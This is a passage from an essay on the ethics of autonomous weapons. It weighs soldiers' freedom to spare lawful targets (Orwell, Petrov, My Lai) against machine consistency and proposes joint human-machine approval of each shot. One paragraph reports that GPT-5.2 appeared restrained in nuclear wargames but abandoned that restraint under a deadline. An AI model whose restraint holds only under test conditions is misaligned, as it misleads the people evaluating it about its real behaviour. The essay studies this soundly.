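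A machine might instead hold some commitments fixed and reason about how to apply them. It could question an order to attack a convoy that seemed to be carrying wounded people, but not whether the wounded matter. The governor already does a crude version of this when it blocks an attack and reports the reason. It cannot judge cases its rules do not cover, and nobody has shown that a more capable machine could do so reliably. Still, this is an engineering problem, and Bellaby needed to show that such a machine was impossible or useless.

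He is more convincing about machines with very broad tasks. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements. A weapon that only intercepts missiles does not need to make them. But a machine that chose how to pursue a whole campaign would meet too many unforeseen situations for its designers to settle the moral questions beforehand, so its actions would depend less on the commitments they had fixed.

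### Must good judgement be unpredictable?

Bellaby also assumes that an agent capable of reflection will be hard to predict, but the behaviour of people with good character suggests otherwise. A platoon may know that its sergeant will never shoot a prisoner, even on a day he has lost two friends. He can consider it, and anger gives him a motive. The soldiers can still rely on him because they know what he cares about, and he would be less predictable if his convictions were weaker.

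People can predict what the sergeant will do without writing down his principles. So even if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, it could still be easy to predict. Simple rules can also produce behaviour that is hard to predict, as the two booksellers' pricing rules did on Amazon.

Character predicts only some decisions well. The soldiers can be sure that the sergeant will spare prisoners, but much less sure how many civilian deaths he would accept to destroy a headquarters. Good people disagree about that, and one good person may be undecided. If commanders need the same answer to such questions every time, judgement won't provide it. Under mission command, they usually need something looser, such as confidence that a lieutenant will achieve the purpose of an order.

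Trusting a machine on the same basis as the sergeant would also be risky. His soldiers have lived with him for months, and they share enough of his fears and attachments to guess how he will react to something new. A machine may have behaved well for reasons unrelated to any concern for prisoners. GPT-5.2 seemed reliably restrained in Kenneth Payne's open-ended nuclear games, but its restraint did not hold when he added a deadline. However, testers can put copies of the same machine through thousands of temptations, which no one can do with a sergeant.

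The details of good judgement may still be hard to predict. When Paul Scharre watched the man with the goats, his commanders could not have predicted that a song would affect what he did. But someone who knew Scharre well would probably have expected him not to shoot a man he had come to believe was a goat herder.

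## What is lost when no one can decline to fire?

If the man with the goats had been an enemy fighter, Paul Scharre could lawfully have shot him or left without firing. Additional Protocol I limits armies to attacking military objectives, but it does not require them to attack every one they find. Sparing an enemy is not a war crime, though a soldier's own commanders may punish him for it if, for example, they have ordered him to fire on anyone who crosses a bridge and he lets someone cross.

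In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base an objection to autonomous weapons on this permission. They assume for the sake of argument that such weapons could obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, but they worry that nobody would be left to make the choice that the law leaves open.

### Orwell and the half-dressed soldier

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it in full view, presumably with a message for an officer. The man was half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at Fascists, he wrote, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

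The philosopher Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), along with others about soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy they had caught off guard. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill a man who is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. But he thinks the refusal to do so is central to those rules, because recognising someone's right to life means recognising a fellow creature worth as much as oneself.

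The song Scharre heard was evidence that the man might be a goat herder, and a better detector might learn to use such evidence. The trousers had no bearing on whether the runner Orwell saw was a soldier. He was one, he had not surrendered, and his message might have helped to kill Orwell's friends. More accurate recognition would not have protected him, because a machine that applied the law perfectly could register the trousers and still have no legal reason to hold its fire.

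### The ability not to shoot

Leveringhaus (2016), in *What's so bad about killer robots?*, objects to autonomous weapons because they remove this kind of last-minute restraint. He accepts that the weapons only carry out targeting decisions that human programmers have made. But a soldier carrying out such a decision can still decline at the last moment, while nobody can once a weapon is operating without supervision. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he calls this ability to decline "the freedom not to pull the trigger" and says that people need it to keep their humanity in war.

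Leveringhaus argues that killing someone can be permissible and still undesirable, particularly in war, where people often die simply for being in the wrong place. This answers the objection that a weapon that never spares enemy soldiers does them no wrong, because they have no moral claim against being killed in battle. Leveringhaus agrees that such a weapon violates no right but denies that rights are all that matters morally.

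Another difficulty is that a modern bomber crew at 15,000 feet is unlikely to see anything that would move it to mercy. Leveringhaus replies that someone in the aircraft still has to decide whether to press the button. He admits that a supervisor may have almost no chance of stopping an automatic weapon in time. In that case, he says, unsupervised weapons differ less from existing ones than they seem to, and many weapons already in use are more troubling than people assume.

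He also concedes that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency. Sparing an enemy soldier is desirable but not obligatory, so accepting that loss to save lives would violate nobody's rights. He asks only that defenders of the weapons show that the gain in lives is large.

Shany and Shereshevsky share his concerns but rely less on mercy. A soldier might hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, and they value all three because each makes a different outcome possible. They argue that on a battlefield of autonomous weapons, neither the people launching the weapons nor the people under attack could reasonably believe that the outcome might change. They connect this to human dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomous people partly shape their own lives.

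Few people would think that a random chance of survival could replace what Orwell did for the runner. Engineers could program a drone to draw a random number before each shot and spare one lawful target in ten. Nobody could know the result beforehand, and the people below might have a better chance of surviving than soldiers would give them. But the random number would have nothing to do with the person being targeted, whereas Orwell held his fire because of something he saw in the man.

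Shany and Shereshevsky's other argument is about the amount of force. The law permits attacks but doesn't require them, so armies can use less force than it allows. The two lawyers fear that autonomous weapons would always use the full force allowed against every lawful target. Suppose patrols see 500 enemy soldiers in a month whom they could lawfully shoot, and let 50 go out of pity, doubt or reluctance to start a fight. Heyns described what soldiers think when they hold back in such cases as "It's lawful, but it's awful." Machines that never let anyone go could kill 50 more people without breaking the law, and they might also find more targets.

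### Has someone already made the choice?

Heller denies that autonomous weapons remove a human decision. Such a weapon applies rules people gave it, so when it kills, the people who chose its targets have decided to kill. He points out that armed forces have long attacked types of target rather than particular ones. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and released a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet. Gunners also fire into areas where they only suspect the enemy is hiding.

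MacIntosh thinks law and morality suit robots partly because people high in an institution make decisions that their subordinates carry out as if automatically.

These are good replies to anyone who says that no human has decided to kill. Leveringhaus agrees that the programmer decides to kill enemy soldiers and the machine only selects which ones. But an earlier human choice does not help the target if nobody can revise it. A navy officer who laid a CAPTOR mine in March could not decide in June to spare a particular submarine.

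Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, consider the earlier choice legally insufficient. Because most wars are now between states and armed groups, with no clear limits of place or time, Lieblich and Benvenisti compare warfare to the power that governments exercise over individuals in peacetime. In their chapter *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, they argue that a state using force in such wars must exercise proper discretion, as administrative law requires of officials. An official who decides on visas, for example, may follow a policy but in many countries must also consider whether an applicant's circumstances call for an exception. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that a machine's deliberation is "controlled by determinations made ex ante [beforehand] by humans", so nobody considers the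 person whom the machine is about to attack.

The comparison suits some wars better than others. A government that keeps a list of suspected militants abroad and kills them over several years is using something like administrative power, and it has time to consider each name. In an infantry battle, a soldier ordered to fire on a ridge is not supposed to reopen the question. Sparing soldiers that decision is part of the purpose of orders, and the law mainly expects soldiers to refuse those that are plainly illegal. If there is a duty to exercise discretion, the commander might perform it for the whole unit. A commander might also perform it when launching a weapon that operates for ten minutes against a column he has just studied, but if the weapon operates for nine hours over a province, he could hardly claim to have considered each person it finds.

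Heller argues that deciding beforehand produces better decisions because, like MacIntosh, he thinks people decide better away from the stress of battle. He adopts a proposal by the engineer M. L. Cummings that people should certify a weapon and its mission in advance rather than try to control it during the attack. In one experiment he cites, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The share of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. The researchers took this to mean that the officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five.

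Those officers were free not to shoot, but that did little to protect the suspects. The experiment is a strong reason to make decisions in advance where possible. But people can only plan for situations they expect. A programmer with a month to think would still not have foreseen Orwell's runner, and one who had somehow imagined him would have had to write a rule about soldiers holding up their trousers.

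### Woodward and Petrov

Some of the best-known people who declined to act did so because they doubted the evidence, and mercy had little to do with it. During the Falklands War in 1982, an aircraft approached the British fleet on an interception course. The law and his rules of engagement allowed Admiral Sandy Woodward to shoot it down, but he decided not to. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. David Whetham, a military ethicist, and Kenneth Payne, who later ran the nuclear wargames with language models, tell the story on the blog Defence in Depth. Six years later, Captain Rogers fired when he faced a similar choice on the Vincennes during a gunfight.

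Whetham and Payne also mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Procedure required him to report the warning to his superiors as genuine, but he reported a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He admitted that he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of missile engines.

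According to Whetham and Payne, if Petrov had reported an attack, the Soviet Union would probably have launched. That is hard to know, because his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they could have waited for radar confirmation. But by not reporting one, he certainly made a catastrophe less likely.

One success is weak evidence that people should generally be free to depart from procedure. People admire Petrov's decision because the alarm was false. If it had been genuine, the same reasoning would have led him to delay a real warning. Correct dismissals are also easy when real attacks are rare. Suppose a system raises a false alarm every two years and a real attack comes once in 200 years. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 100 times out of 101 but would miss the only attack.

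The result also depended on who was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, career soldiers used to obeying orders, would have passed the warning on. If he was right, the outcome was a matter of luck, and a rule requiring confirmation by radar would have given protection on every shift. A machine could have followed that rule, but somebody would have had to think of it first. Whetham and Payne say it is unclear how anyone could build a system that keeps checking evidence after it has met all the designers' criteria. They think machines might make better ethical decisions than people in most everyday situations, but that the extreme situations are the ones that matter.

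This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, since a single mistaken launch could do more harm than thousands of correct decisions could make up for. It is a good reason to require a person's agreement before any launch. A rifleman's case is different, because his ordinary mistakes may kill more people than his rare insights save.

### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers may also decline to fire because an order is illegal. The law requires them to refuse an order to commit an obvious crime, such as shooting prisoners, and a soldier who obeys one generally cannot use the order as a defence. A commander who wants to commit an atrocity therefore needs other people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or report it.

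Even a small chance of refusal adds up across a unit. Suppose an officer needs 30 soldiers to massacre a village, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If a single technician, just as likely to refuse as each soldier, can launch enough drones to do the same thing, the chance of a refusal falls to 5 per cent.

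Soldiers influence one another, and one refusal may achieve little. When American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, a few refused to shoot, but others carried on. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson intervened by landing between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He got the villagers flown out and reported the killing. At Kunduz, the pilots suggested a low pass instead of an attack, but they dropped the bombs when the colonel said no.

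Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that commanders could get an immoral order carried out much more easily by a machine than by soldiers. Heller answers that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whatever its operator ordered. He thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians are killed deliberately. He also expects that a criminal order to a machine would leave a trace in its records, which would help prosecutors.

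Such a lock would restrain a junior officer who had lost his temper. It would do much less against a government that wanted the massacre, because the government would control the lock. In Arkin's design, for example, two people together can change the permanent rules. A commander could also label everyone in the village a fighter, and the machine would act on that label unless its designers had allowed camera data to override it. Soldiers also act on such lies, though some stop when they see who is actually there.

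### Cruelty as well as compassion

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons consider the civilians saved by human compassion but overlook those killed by human cruelty. Compassion can save a civilian only if the soldier knows that the person is a civilian, so it could not have prevented deaths caused by misidentification. By one estimate he cites, these made up 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq; by another, they made up 50 per cent in Afghanistan. Heller also weighs the civilians whom compassion does save against those whom soldiers murder. A project that tracks mass killings listed 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed.

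Heller also doubts that mercy towards enemy soldiers is common, or always good. He cites a figure that about 90 per cent of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy in combat. In one of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy noticed a German enjoying the spring weather in full view of their trenches. They argued about whether to kill him, then frightened him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the trenches were. Heller adds that nobody knows what the German did next, and that he might have gone on to execute prisoners. If enough soldiers spared their enemies, their side would lose the war, which would be good only if their side was the aggressor.

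The Vietnam figure does not show that mercy is rare, because a soldier who fires in most battles but spares one man still counts among the 90 per cent. Reliable counts of spared enemies are hard to find because decisions not to fire usually go unrecorded.

The mass killings are also a problem for Heller's comparison. Killing on that scale is usually the policy of a government or an armed group, and replacing its soldiers with machines would not change the policy. The comparison favours machines when commanders want to obey the law but cannot stop angry soldiers from taking revenge, and it favours soldiers when commanders want atrocities but some of their troops are reluctant. A general claim about which is safer therefore requires a guess about who will own the machines.

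### Could designers add mercy?

Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would be weaker if machines could hold back where the law lets them fire. Simple forms of such restraint are already feasible, because programmers could give a weapon limits stricter than the law, as NATO's rules in Afghanistan did for soldiers. Machines would therefore use all the force the law permits only if their owners set them to. Once engineers can make a drone recognise unarmed soldiers who are asleep or washing, a force could also forbid it to attack them. The drone would then spare them every time it recognised them, whereas human soldiers do so only now and then.

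Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build machines that imitate human restraint, and are not sure that states have any reason to. They also warn that such a machine might copy human fear and hatred too, and say that even a merciful one would be following a script.

Enemies can also exploit consistent mercy. If drones never attacked a man holding up his trousers, enemy messengers would soon hold up theirs to avoid attack. Orwell's enemies could not exploit his reaction because they could not have predicted it.

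In 2009 the ICRC tried to make some of this restraint compulsory by publishing guidance that soldiers should use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. This could mean capturing an enemy who posed no immediate threat. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, important states and commentators largely rejected the guidance. Governments that will not accept this limit for their soldiers may be reluctant to build it into their weapons.

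### Lives, freedom and what attackers owe

Suppose soldiers go through 1,000 tense encounters in a war. Out of fear, anger or confusion, they wrongly kill 60 civilians and surrendering soldiers. They also spare 20 enemies whom they could lawfully have killed. In the same encounters, autonomous machines would wrongly kill 15 people and spare nobody. These invented figures describe the hardest case for critics of autonomous weapons, in which human variability causes more deaths than it prevents.

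If the freedom not to fire is valuable only because it spares lives, the force should use the machines. They would kill the 20 enemies whom soldiers would have let go, but would avoid 45 wrongful killings. If the machines wrongly killed 50 people instead of 15, they would avoid only ten wrongful killings, and the soldiers would be the better choice. On this view, mercy has no value beyond the lives it saves, so Orwell's restraint counts as one life saved at most, and less if the runner later killed someone.

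Someone who values the freedom to decline to fire for its own sake could prefer soldiers to machines even if 25 more people died. It is hard to see why civilians should die so that soldiers can keep the ability to show mercy. Leveringhaus would allow machines to replace soldiers if the gain was large enough, and Shany and Shereshevsky would allow it if the machines did dramatically better than people. None of them gives a figure. Their view is more persuasive when the death tolls are close, or when the freedom protects other people, as it does when a soldier refuses to take part in a massacre.

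A third possibility is that attackers owe the people they attack a decision by someone who could spare them. Benefits to other people do not normally cancel such a debt. Heyns took this view, writing that people facing a machine have no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The UN Human Rights Committee, on which Heyns and Shany both served, warned in 2019 that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, and said that states should not use them without first establishing that their use is consistent with that right. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law might therefore require human control during an attack, since the law of war does not address the point, though they concede that states may not accept this.

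But the people the soldiers killed wrongly have the strongest claim in the example, because they had a right not to be shot at all, whereas Leveringhaus accepts that an enemy soldier has no right to mercy. Most of the 45 extra victims would presumably have preferred the machine. Heller quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bomber's attack is any less cruel because its commander might in principle have been merciful.

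A force does not have to choose between soldiers alone and machines alone, however. To keep the freedom not to fire, a soldier needs only the power to stop a shot. Nothing in the arguments for that freedom requires that the soldier can also fire when the machine objects. A force could therefore make every shot depend on the agreement of both. If software blocked three-quarters of the soldiers' wrongful shots, the results would be:

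| Who decides | Wrongful killings | Lawful targets spared |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | 60 | 20 |
| Machines alone | 15 | 0 |
| Both must agree | 15 | 20 |

The arrangement has drawbacks that the table leaves out. The software would sometimes block a lawful shot that soldiers needed to save their own lives. Soldiers might also start to fire whenever the software allowed it, and then they would spare fewer than 20. Heller cites research showing that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that neither expertise nor warnings eliminate this tendency. Requiring both the soldier and the software to approve a shot also takes time, which the crew of a ship under missile attack does not have. Very little mercy is lost if a gun fires at missiles without human approval, because a missile has nobody aboard, but much more is lost if the approaching object might be an airliner.
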